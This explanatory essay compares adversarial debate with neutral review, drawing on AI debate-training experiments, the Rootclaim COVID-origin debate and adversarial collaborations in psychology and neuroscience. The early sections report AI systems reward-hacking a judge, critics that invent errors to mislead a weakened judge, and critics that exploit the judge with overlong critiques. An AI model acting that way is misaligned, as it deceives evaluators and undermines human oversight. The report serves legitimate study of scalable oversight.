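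Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the accuracy of the proposer's answers peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a system learns to obtain a high score from its evaluator without doing the task well. With a critic, accuracy improved more slowly but then stayed close to its peak. The peak was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered a little under half of what the proposer lost by learning from a fallible judge:

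(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 = 45%

Avoiding the later decline is more useful than the extra 2 points. A developer with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but would not need an AI judge. Without a key, the developer sees only that the judge's approval is still rising. The DeepMind team does not know exactly why the critic keeps the judge reliable. Training with a critic also took more steps, partly because only about half of the training went into solving problems.

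### Told to be fair, rewarded for winning

The DeepMind team wrote two sets of instructions for the critic. In the "Honest Broker" version, they told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws. In the "Incentive-Aligned" version, they told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Both versions used the same reward, the share of the judge's votes that went against the proposer.

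The two critics ended up behaving alike. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also raised trivial objections to the problem's wording.

The reward explains why. Suppose the proposer's solution is right, and the judge votes against it 5% of the time when the critic concedes and 15% of the time when the critic raises a trivial objection. The objection usually fails, but it earns three times as much reward as the concession, so each round of training makes the critic slightly more likely to object. The instruction to be fair influences the critic's initial behavior, which training then changes according to the reward.

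This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the choice between an advocate and an even-handed reviewer. It implies that telling people to be fair while rewarding them for winning does not produce even-handed review. The neutral students in the 1973 mock-trial experiment, whose pay did not depend on the verdict, did report the evidence fairly. Both results suggest checking what an investigator gains from each verdict before relying on their terms of reference.

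Neither version of the critic remained fair, so the result does not show that a fair critic is less useful than a hostile one. In a smaller test, the team rewarded a critic when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it gained from defending right solutions as well as attacking wrong ones. Its reward rose only slowly. Another version, rewarded for classifying the solutions itself, learned to do so accurately. The model could therefore learn to recognise correct solutions but had trouble persuading the judge, perhaps because the judge rarely changed its verdict or was inconsistent. Both tests used an answer key to set the reward, which is impossible in an unresolved dispute.

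Rewarding a model for winning can also override an instruction to deceive, but only when deception loses votes. When the team told the proposer to give wrong answers, training led it to stop following the instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with normal instructions. But when the team told a critic to mislead a deliberately weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors because the judge accepted them.

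The team accepts that its critic may be dishonest. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, it compares the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. The training is meant to produce a good proposer, and users see only the proposer's first answer, so a false criticism does little harm if the proposer still learns to solve problems. In a factual dispute, however, people want a verdict, so a critic who persuades the judge to reject a true claim defeats the purpose of the procedure.

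### Why critiques had to be short

In the first trials without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge tended to mistake longer critiques for stronger ones. The critic also had the advantage of going second. It could fit its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer had to write something that would survive any attack. Since the critic won whether or not the solution was right, the proposer's reward no longer depended on accuracy, and accuracy collapsed.

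The team therefore penalised critiques above a word limit, which ranged from 50 to 150 words in different runs. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. The word limit kept the game balanced but may have prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors, which can take more than 150 words. The team thinks a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it.

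The answer key mattered here too, because it let the team see accuracy collapse and find rules that prevented it. The organisers of a debate on an open question would see only that one side kept winning, which could mean that it was exploiting the judge or that it was right.

### Whether the critic needs training

A critic could help just by being present, or because training has made it a better opponent. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to separate these effects without training any model. For each question, the group had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A judge scored every combination. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer picked its highest-scoring solution from a random sample and the critic picked its most damaging critique. Picking from a larger sample imitates more training.

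When the proposer picked the programs that the judge rated highest, the chosen programs became less accurate as the number of options grew. Adding a critic prevented this. Making the critic more competitive, by having it pick the most damaging of ten critiques instead of using its first, made no measurable difference in these tests.

The DeepMind team, by contrast, found in preliminary trials that critics not trained alongside the proposer were no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. The two findings may be compatible, because a long training run gives the proposer many more chances to find arguments that defeat an unchanging critic than selecting from a small number of attempts does. Arcadia Alignment suggests that its proposer may not have been under enough pressure for a better critic to matter. Its main analysis also used only 28 questions, too few to detect a small gain. Its critics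 had no private space for reasoning, and they sometimes raised several false objections before finding the real flaw, which made the judge distrust them.

The researchers also checked whether debate helped only because it used more computing. They gave a proposer with no critic as much room to think as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programs and logic puzzles but not on formal mathematical proofs. This comparison is fairer than most because both conditions had similar resources, but the proposer used its extra effort to improve its own solution, and nobody reviewed that solution independently.

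In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team also describes a similar training experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). In that experiment, the proposer became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with baseless criticisms and the judge became less reliable. The DeepMind team points out that the model could already solve most of the problems, and that Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

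The proposer's answers can improve in training while the judge's verdicts get worse. Suppose the judge at first approves 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, but after the critic learns to exaggerate, it approves only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge still approves right solutions more often than wrong ones, so the proposer keeps learning, but the judge now rejects 70% of right solutions. Training can succeed as long as right answers score higher than wrong ones on average, whereas a person who needs to know whether a particular claim is true needs a reliable verdict on that claim. Success in training is therefore weak evidence that debate would settle a factual dispute.

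### When a reply helps

The evidence on rebuttals seems mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that three rounds of debate were no better than one. The DeepMind team found no benefit from letting the proposer answer the critic when the judge was at its normal strength. The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply helped more, bringing the proposer's accuracy close to what it had reached with the normal judge and no reply.

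The difference probably depends on whether the judge can check a criticism without help. A judge who can work through the mathematics will find out whether the alleged error exists, while a weaker judge has to take the critic's word for it unless someone replies. In the illness case, a judge with medical training might have noticed the exaggerated ratio of 1/20 without waiting for the accuser to object.

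Letting the proposer reply can also mislead the judge. In the experiment by Arcadia Alignment, replies made the selected answers more accurate on programs and logic puzzles but less accurate on formal proofs. On the proofs, the proposer won more often after replying while its accuracy fell, so the replies must have led the judge to accept some faulty proofs.

### What mathematics and code leave out

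The experiments that let the judge see everything mostly used problems with definite, checkable answers. Such problems let researchers measure reward hacking, but they lack several of the difficulties that make empirical claims contested.

A single error can show that a program or proof is wrong, but an empirical explanation can be true and still have evidence against it, as the factory explanation would if hospital admissions stayed flat by coincidence. Critics can nearly always make a valid objection to an empirical explanation, so the judge has to decide how much the objection matters. None of these experiments tested how well judges do this. They also scored verdicts mainly as right or wrong, although the best available answer to a contested question is often a probability.

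The problems also contain all the information needed to solve them, so nobody has to interview a witness, request a record or discover that a laboratory kept old blood samples. The experiments therefore don't test the argument that advocates search harder than neutral investigators.

To predict whether a critic will help, Elasky and colleagues advise developers to check whether the critic is a better classifier than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The first check requires known answers, so nobody can do it on a live dispute. An organiser could test the critic on old disputes that later evidence resolved, but those may have been easier than the ones that remain open. Elasky and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to tasks without checkable answers. Carro and colleagues found that debate gave AI judges mixed results on general scientific claims.

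Definite answers are hard to get even in programming. Elasky and Nakasako found that 171 of the 1,140 problems in their original test set had faulty tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Debates often exposed these faults when consultancy did not, because two debaters who disagreed about a solution sometimes turned out to be reading the problem differently. Repairing the set raised the accuracy of verdicts by 20 to 25 points, far more than most changes in debate format did. Empirical disputes contain similar ambiguities. Two experts may disagree about whether a factory "caused" an illness because one means some of the cases and the other means most of them. Debate may be a good way to discover such a misunderstanding, but someone would still have to rewrite the question before the judge's verdict could mean much.

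## The origin of COVID-19 examined under both designs

Doctors in Wuhan, China, identified the first known cases of COVID-19 in December 2019. Two explanations have dominated the argument since then. One is that the virus passed to people from animals, probably wildlife on sale at the city's Huanan Seafood Market. The other is that it escaped from a laboratory, most likely the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses about six miles from the market. Nobody has established which is true, so unlike the COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues gave to AI debaters, this question has no known answer to check against. The case can therefore show what each design revealed, but not which one got the answer right.

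### Rootclaim's calculation

The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, a group that publishes probabilities for disputed questions. It uses the calculation from the illness example but limits how much any single piece of evidence can count, in case the analysis contains a mistake. For example, the virus has a furin cleavage site, a short insertion in its genetic code that helps it infect human airways. No other known virus in its immediate family has one. Wilf said he could have put the chance of the site evolving naturally at 1 in a million, but he used 1 in 20.

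Before the debate, Rootclaim estimated an 89% probability that COVID-19 came from the accidental release of a virus from gain-of-function research, according to beza1e1's *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins*. Such research gives viruses new abilities in order to study them. By April 2024, Rootclaim put the probability of a laboratory origin at 94%.

This has the form of symmetric review, but Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any conclusion Rootclaim had published. The team may have had no stake in the answer while it was working, but after the offer its money and reputation depended on one answer.

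Rootclaim also has trouble showing that its method works. It counts an analysis that blamed rebels for a chemical attack in Syria as a success, and says later findings proved the analysis right. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, those findings come from a volunteer report with some connection to Rootclaim, and Western governments have not changed their view.

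### Official reviews

An international team that the World Health Organization (WHO) convened with China visited Wuhan in early 2021 and rated four routes by which the virus could have reached people. It rated spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely", direct spread from bats "possible to likely", imported frozen food "possible", and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The head of the WHO then said the laboratory route needed further investigation. The team had depended on Chinese authorities for access and much of its data.

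The WHO then set up a standing panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). Its members reviewed published studies, heard from researchers and asked governments for unpublished records. In June 2025, SAGO reported that the weight of the available evidence favoured an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species. It could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the requested information about the Wuhan laboratories. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked SAGO to remove their names from the report.

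In the summary that US intelligence agencies declassified in 2023, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured an animal origin with low confidence. The Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence, and the FBI did so with moderate confidence. Two agencies, including the CIA, were undecided. In January 2025 the CIA also favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence. In intelligence reports, low confidence means the information is thin or questionable, so these agencies disagreed less sharply than a count of their positions suggests.

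"Laboratory origin" also covers different claims. Almost all the agencies thought the virus was not genetically engineered, while Rootclaim's leading hypothesis was that it was. An agency could favour a laboratory accident and still reject Rootclaim's account of it.

Some official judgments rest on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. *This is Going to Surprise Some People* (Turley, 2026) quotes Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House response to COVID-19. Jha says he took the job thinking the outbreak was almost surely natural, and now considers a laboratory leak more likely because of information he has seen. Readers who have not seen that information cannot assign it a likelihood ratio.

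Finding reviewers without a stake is also hard. Virologists are best qualified to assess a virus, but a laboratory origin would damage their field. The University of Sydney's *covid conspiracies hamper our ability to prevent next pandemic* (2025) presents the view of experts who concluded in 2020 that the virus very likely came from animals. They say that, like SAGO, they evaluated several hypotheses, and that no evidence for a laboratory origin has emerged. They are hardly neutral, however, after five years of political attacks over that conclusion. During the debate, Wilf cited leaked messages from early 2020 in which leading virologists privately put the odds of a laboratory origin at about even.

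### The debate

Peter Miller, who describes himself as a physics student, programmer and mountaineer, accepted Wilf's bet. Each side put up $100,000, a large part of Miller's savings. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest account in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*. Alexander held the stakes for a $1,000 fee, and he wrote as someone whom one side had persuaded, having moved from near 50% to 90% for an animal origin.

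The two sides advertised for judges and agreed on Will van Treuren, who has a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who has worked on viruses. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus, and how to combine the evidence. In each, both sides argued for an hour and a half and then spent up to three hours answering questions from the judges and from each other. The sides shared slides ten days ahead and answered written questions before they met. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the session on genetics.

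The debate therefore included cross-examination, which most of the AI experiments lacked. The two judges gave separate verdicts and could declare a draw, but both decided for Miller.

Miller had estimated that an unbiased judge would side with him 80% of the time. If the two judges' errors were independent, the chance of both ruling against him was 20% × 20%, or 4%. If the judges always agreed, the chance would be 20%.

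### Three points that questioning changed

The judges, Stansifer and van Treuren, wrote decisions of about 30,000 and 10,000 words respectively. The exchanges they judged covered dozens of points, and three of these show what questioning could achieve.

Wilf cited a newspaper report of 92 possible cases from as early as November 2019. If the cases were real, the virus was spreading before anyone at the market fell ill. Miller replied that the WHO team had already examined those 92 cases and rejected all of them. The team had started with 76,253 records of fever and respiratory illness, picked out the 92 that looked most like COVID-19, and reviewed those more closely. It also tested blood from 67 of the 92 people and found no antibodies.

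The blood tests are weaker evidence than they seem. About 4.4% of Wuhan residents had caught the virus by the time the city's first outbreak ended. If antibodies lasted, 67 randomly chosen residents would all test negative only about 5% of the time (0.956^67). The antibodies had probably faded in the year or more before the tests, as the WHO team itself warned, so the tests provide little evidence about infections in November. The clinical review still counts against the 92 cases having been COVID-19. Here an even-handed team had done the search, and an advocate with money at stake made sure the judges heard the result.

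The second point was the insertion. Deigin told the judges that the Wuhan institute and American partners had applied in 2018 for money to add such sites to bat viruses. This covers only half of a likelihood ratio, however damning it makes the insertion look. Miller supplied the other half by asking how probable the following details would be if engineers had made the virus. The funder had rejected the application, which assigned the engineering to the University of North Carolina. The institute's published lists contained no virus close enough to serve as a starting point. Nobody had used this odd site before, and virologists would have expected it to work badly.

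Deigin answered that laboratories often hold samples they have not yet published, and that researchers might choose a natural-looking site to learn how such sites arise. This is possible, but each extra assumption makes the engineering hypothesis less probable. If the insertion had a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising naturally and a 1 in 500 chance of being what engineers would make, it would favour engineering by only 2 to 1. These figures are invented, and Alexander thought neither side had calculated the real ones satisfactorily.

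On the third point, questioning weakened the eventual winner's case. Miller argued that the institute's location was less of a coincidence than it seemed, because Beijing, Shanghai and other cities also had high-security laboratories. Under questioning, it emerged that those laboratories did much less work on coronaviruses, so Wuhan was unusual. Miller then had to rely on an estimate of the chance that a natural outbreak would begin in Wuhan anyway. He put it at 3%, or perhaps 10% because Wuhan was a centre of the wildlife trade, while Wilf put it at 1.5%.

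### Cautious odds against extreme odds

Wilf's main complaint about the discount, in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), is that it favoured whichever side claimed more. When the judges could not settle a point, Wilf writes, they arrived at "some average of the two". Rootclaim had argued the strongest version of the rival case and kept its own figures moderate, while Miller claimed that a laboratory outbreak had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing at the market.

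The arithmetic supports the complaint in principle. The table uses only two pieces of evidence, the insertion and the market, and treats them as independent.

| How the judge reads the figures | Insertion, odds for a laboratory | Market, odds for animals | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side discounts | 1,000,000 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 for a laboratory |
| Only Wilf discounts | 20 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 | 500 to 1 for animals |
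| Both discount to the same limit | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 | Even |

The evidence is the same in every row. A debater can safely be charitable to an opponent only if the opponent does the same or the judge corrects for the difference. A symmetric team avoids this problem by applying one discount throughout, though it still must decide how large that discount should be.

Wilf gave a good reason to limit how strongly any one piece of evidence can count. A prosecutor may say that only one innocent person in a billion would match the DNA from a crime scene. But if laboratories mix up samples in one case out of a thousand, a match can't raise the odds of guilt by more than a factor of about 1,000. Alexander agreed but showed that this caution can go too far. Someone who thinks of 100 ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow, and refuses to be more than 99% sure of ruling out each one, ends up with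 only a 37% probability that it will rise.

Miller says he was answering in kind. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 in favour of a laboratory origin to illustrate what the calculation would give without any discount. Miller responded with a slide that multiplied some twenty improbabilities into odds of around 10^25 to 1 the other way. Alexander first presented the slide as a serious estimate that was partly a joke, but later apologised on Astral Codex Ten and said the figures were entirely "trolling". Wilf had asked Alexander to print his discounted figures and Miller had not asked for any change, so the published comparison set Wilf's moderate numbers against Miller's extreme ones.

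The slide was a joke, but it shows how such numbers arise. It put the chance that engineers would choose the odd site at 1 in 10, and the chance that they would add an unusual extra piece to it at 1 in 20. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200, but a researcher testing strange sites would probably do both.

The judges' totals do not look like a simple average of the two sides. In the comparison, Wilf's figures came to about 500 to 1 for a laboratory and Miller's to about 5 × 10^20 to 1 for animals. The geometric mean of those odds is a billion to 1 for animals. Averaging the probabilities would have given about 50%, however high Miller's odds were. Stansifer's figures came to about 1,300 to 1 for animals and van Treuren's to about 300 to 1 for animals.

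Wilf may still be right about particular items. Alexander thought that the judges mostly accepted Rootclaim's cautious figure for the insertion as the most Rootclaim could claim. But both judges said that the calculation did not decide their verdicts. Stansifer doubted that the method was suitable at all and did a calculation because he had criticised Rootclaim's. Van Treuren used both calculation and intuition, got the same answer from each, and thought that such calculations hide the intuition in the choice of numbers.

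### A dispute that came down to one number

After the verdict, Wilf and Alexander exchanged emails and found that they disagreed mainly about the market. Miller's 1 in 10,000 is roughly the share of Wuhan's residents who were vendors at the market. Wilf objected that this is only the probability of a market outbreak if the virus came from a laboratory, and that it has to be compared with the probability if the virus came from animals. He put the second probability below 3%, because wildlife also infects people at farms and restaurants. He thought it overconfident to put the first below 1%, since the market was crowded, cold and wet. On those figures, an outbreak at the market favours an animal origin by about 3 to 1 at most.

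Alexander began with odds of 10,000 to 1. He divided by four because the market was only one of the places where wildlife could have infected someone, and by five out of respect for Wilf's confidence, which left 500 to 1. Rootclaim calculated that if Alexander gave the market no weight, his other figures would imply a 94% probability of a laboratory origin.

The dispute had narrowed to how often a laboratory outbreak would first be noticed in a market. Nobody has a set of such outbreaks to count, so no judge could check the number, as was also the case with the flat hospital admissions in the illness example.

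The closest substitute was a group of later outbreaks in China, when the country had almost no cases. Wilf said that about half of them began in markets, even though nobody thinks those viruses came from local wildlife. Miller replied that infected goods had started them. Investigators traced the best-documented outbreak, at Beijing's Xinfadi market, to a salmon stall and found the virus on five of 3,582 sealed fish from its supplier. The strain resembled European ones. Wilf asked why the same goods had not caused clusters in the other places that received them. Alexander answered that docks and seafood warehouses had also had outbreaks, but conceded that Chinese authorities are inclined to blame imported food. Both sides had reason to keep their own estimates after the exchange.

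An even-handed team that wrote down both probabilities from the start would probably have found this disagreement faster, but it might not have resolved it any better. Alexander and Daniel Filan, who also watched the debate and did his own calculation, had no money on the result, yet their total odds and the judges' ranged from about 16 to 1 to 1,300 to 1 in favor of an animal origin. Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in Rootclaim's method and see whether they reached similar answers separately. Wilf doubted that this would persuade many people, but it would directly test whether the method gives consistent results.

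### Errors that surfaced later

Speakers at a live debate can be wrong without anyone noticing in time. Miller confused two kinds of laboratory mice when discussing a mutation, and admitted it as soon as he realised. Alexander considers this about the only mistake Miller made in 15 hours. But critics have since challenged some of the studies Miller relied on.

A 2022 paper in *Science* by Pekar and colleagues concluded that the virus had probably passed into people twice. Miller used it to argue that two early strains had both come from market animals, which would be hard to explain if a single laboratory worker had started the outbreak. Econ Journal Watch's *Michael Weissman on Lab Leak and Science* describes an error that Angus McCowan first noticed in the paper's calculation. Correcting it makes one introduction more likely than two. This removes one of Miller's supporting arguments but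 does not refute an animal origin, since a single infection at the market could also have led to both strains.

The other challenge goes further. Weissman (2026), in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, disputes the analysis by Worobey and colleagues that placed the first infections at the market, and argues that the virus reached people earlier and somewhere else. Alexander had answered earlier criticisms of that analysis by saying that its result holds even if up to half of the cases are wrong, and that the first five known patients all worked at the market.

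The live format is only partly responsible for such errors. Reviewers at *Science* also missed the mistake in the calculation, though they were not working under a debate's time limits. A debate's verdict is also final, so a correction two months later does not change the payout. An even-handed panel can issue a revised report, as the CIA in effect did when it changed its position.

New evidence also kept arriving, including early drafts of the 2018 application. These contained a comment that the Chinese partners would do some of the laboratory tests, even though the text stressed American work. Miller replied that those tests were not the kind needed to create the virus. Wilf and Deigin thought it telling that all the new evidence favoured their side. Alexander had the impression that people on any side of an argument tend to see later evidence as favouring them.

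Checking claims also takes far more work than making them. In *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*, Rasmussen describes spending nearly five hours with colleagues fact-checking a single talk by a supporter of the laboratory theory. With 100 paid hours each, the two judges could check some of what they heard, but not every study behind it.

### Skill and preparation

Wilf also thought that Miller was a better debater. In his closing argument, he said that Miller had put in more time and probably knew more about the subject than anyone else in the world. Alexander says Miller recalled details of every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. Wilf now wants future debates to be in writing, with more chances to learn what the judges are thinking. Alexander sympathised with both changes but doubted they would have changed this result. Wilf offered a rematch, but Miller declined.

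A written format would reduce the advantage of a good memory. It would do less about unequal preparation, since Miller's knowledge came from long study before the debate. Knowledge also doesn't distort the outcome the way quick speaking does. If Miller won the argument about the 92 cases because he had read the WHO report, the judges were right to be persuaded.

Wilf's offer to debate anyone may have made the mismatch more likely, because the people most likely to risk $100,000 know the subject well and expect to win. Open challenges therefore tend to attract strong opponents. This helps expose flaws in the challenger's case, but it makes a defeat weaker evidence that the case is false.

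Viewers also seem to have distinguished winning the debate from being right. A prediction market on who would win began at 70% for Wilf and moved heavily towards Miller as the videos came out. A separate market on whether the virus came from a laboratory fell only from about 70% to 60%. Bettors may have attributed Miller's success more to skill than to being right, though many in the second market had probably not watched the videos.

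The result of one debate between one pair of opponents could reflect the format or the debaters' ability. Separating the two would take several debates with different people on each side, some live and some written. A fairer comparison with symmetric review would give an even-handed team the same documents and the same 100 hours. The closest to this was a study by Good Judgment, a group of forecasters with strong records, who examined the question in depth and put the probability of an animal origin at 75%. But they listed the Rootclaim debate among the ten sources they found most interesting, so their answer is not independent of it.

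### Evidence that neither design could reach

The judges in the debate also heard little about the possibility that researchers were infected by a natural virus they had collected from bats, because neither side had to defend it. Wilf's side argued for an engineered virus, and much of Miller's case on genetics counts against engineering but not against that kind of accident. His argument from the market applies to both. SAGO, by contrast, could consider an accident without deciding whether anyone had altered the virus.

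Participants in both designs lacked the same records. SAGO asked China for genetic sequences from hundreds of early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and information about safety at the city's laboratories, but did not receive them. According to Astral Codex Ten, officials had the market's animals killed within weeks without testing any of its raccoon dogs, the species Miller considered the most likely source. A $100,000 prize gave Miller and Wilf a reason to search everything that was public, but it did not give them access to unreleased records.

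Shin's model supports treating secrecy as evidence of a leak, as some people do, only if the silent party would have spoken had the facts favoured it. The Chinese government had reasons to hide both a laboratory accident and an outbreak from a badly regulated wildlife trade, and it promoted the theory that the virus had arrived from abroad. If it would have withheld the records in either case, its silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

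## Adversarial collaborations and rival teams in practice

Before their COVID-19 debate, Wilf and Miller agreed on the judges, the stakes and the timetable, but not on how much an outbreak at the market should count as evidence. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides address that kind of question before they see any data, by recording what each possible result would mean.

### The protocol

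The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew up the best-known protocol, and Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a version that they had revised after trying it themselves. It has eight steps:

1. A researcher who wants to attack a rival's paper proposes a joint study instead. If the differences run deep, the two sides ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter.
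2. They design a first study together. Each side names results that would change its mind, at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret results it does not expect. The arbiter writes this down, so that nobody can misremember it later.
3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication.
4. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment.
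5. They commit to publishing a single article. If they still disagree, each side writes its own discussion, to a length fixed beforehand.
6. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.
7. Everyone works to agreed deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish.

The arbiter has less power than the judge of a debate, since readers decide who was right. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented the method as new, but their *Erratum* (2001) credits Latham, Erez and Locke with a similar joint study in 1988.

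### The Linda dispute

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had told people about Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. Most people thought it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman explained the error by proposing that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist.

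Ralph Hertwig doubted that people make this error when asked how many of 100 such women fit each description. He suspected that some participants took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", which could produce the error. In the first joint experiment, people estimated on average that 58 of the 100 women were feminists and 25 were bank tellers. Someone with those estimates who counted everyone in either group should have answered between 58 and 83. The average answer for the combined phrase was 40, which could have resulted if a quarter or more of the participants read it that way.

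Hertwig therefore proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which rules out the second reading. He predicted that this wording would eliminate the error, and Kahneman predicted that the error would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each participant estimated only one of the target descriptions, sometimes along with filler occupations or activities. The table gives the average estimates out of 100.

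| Experiment | Filler items | Bank tellers | Combined with "and" | Combined with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, designed jointly | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first result favoured Kahneman. Hertwig then suggested removing the filler, and the error disappeared under his wording, which Kahneman called a complete surprise. Kahneman then added more filler, and the error came back. Each man proposed a new condition after a result he disliked, much as the law students of 1973 searched hardest when the facts were against them.

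Both sides came to agree that filler makes people compare descriptions and that this makes the error more likely, which nobody had predicted. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override the pull of resemblance. But Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had conclusively ruled out ambiguity as an explanation, while Hertwig thought it explained the results of the second well.

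Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, they found the error for Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation. They did not find the error in a second story, about a man called James, where the original results had also been inconsistent. The evidence from this separate team therefore leans towards Kahneman on the point in dispute.

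### Two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration so far tested two theories of how brain activity produces conscious experience. In integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and the theory's supporters locate this network mainly at the back of the brain. In global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part in this broadcast.

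The Cogitate Consortium, a group of neutral researchers, worked out opposing predictions with the leading supporters of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, two years before the results. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, using data from 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

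The consortium measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants and magnetic fields in the brains of another 102. It also recorded from electrodes that doctors had already implanted in 34 patients with epilepsy. Only neutral teams collected and analysed the data. For the two methods that need no surgery, they developed the analysis on a third of the participants and ran the final tests on the rest.

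| Question | Integrated information theory | Result | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | Best at the back of the brain, with nothing gained by adding the prefrontal cortex | As predicted | In the prefrontal cortex too | Yes for the category of picture, mostly no for the direction it faced |
| How does activity follow the picture over time? | It lasts at the back of the brain as long as the picture does | Yes for category, no for direction | The prefrontal cortex responds when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Only when it appeared |
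| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Only briefly | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | Not by the agreed measure, but yes by another |

Integrated information theory was damaged most by the lack of lasting synchrony, and workspace theory by the missing response when the picture vanished. The second failure is harder to explain away, because none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded both when the picture appeared and when it vanished, although the same analysis found ten electrodes elsewhere that did. The synchrony test was weaker because, in one analysis, only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas relevant to integrated information theory, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

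The theories were also not equally at risk. Supporters of integrated information theory had agreed beforehand that the first prediction was not critical to it, so its failure would have done the theory little harm. Ferrante and colleagues also tested each theory's claim about where in the brain consciousness occurs, not the mathematical or computational idea at its core, so a theorist could revise the location and keep the idea. The consortium declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

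Neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory took the lasting activity at the back of the brain as support for it. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, workspace supporters published their own reading of the same data. The only outright concession was on a different question. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who supports integrated information theory, bet a philosopher that science would soon find the seat of consciousness in the brain. He later admitted that he had lost, and Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* cites the Cogitate results as backing for that admission.

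The New York Times (2025) also describes the study as caught up in the same combative disputes that its organisers had hoped to avoid. After the first results became public in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that the experiment had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's core. Scientific American reports that Koch thinks the results provoked the letter, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth attributes it to a field with too many imprecise theories.

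Supporters of both theories nevertheless continue to work together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests of the theories in monkeys and mice.

### Forecasts of AI risk

When a dispute is about the distant future and no experiment can settle it, the two sides can look for earlier events that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to do this in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who thought AI might well cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought this very unlikely. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff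 at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

The participants read, debated online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
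| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
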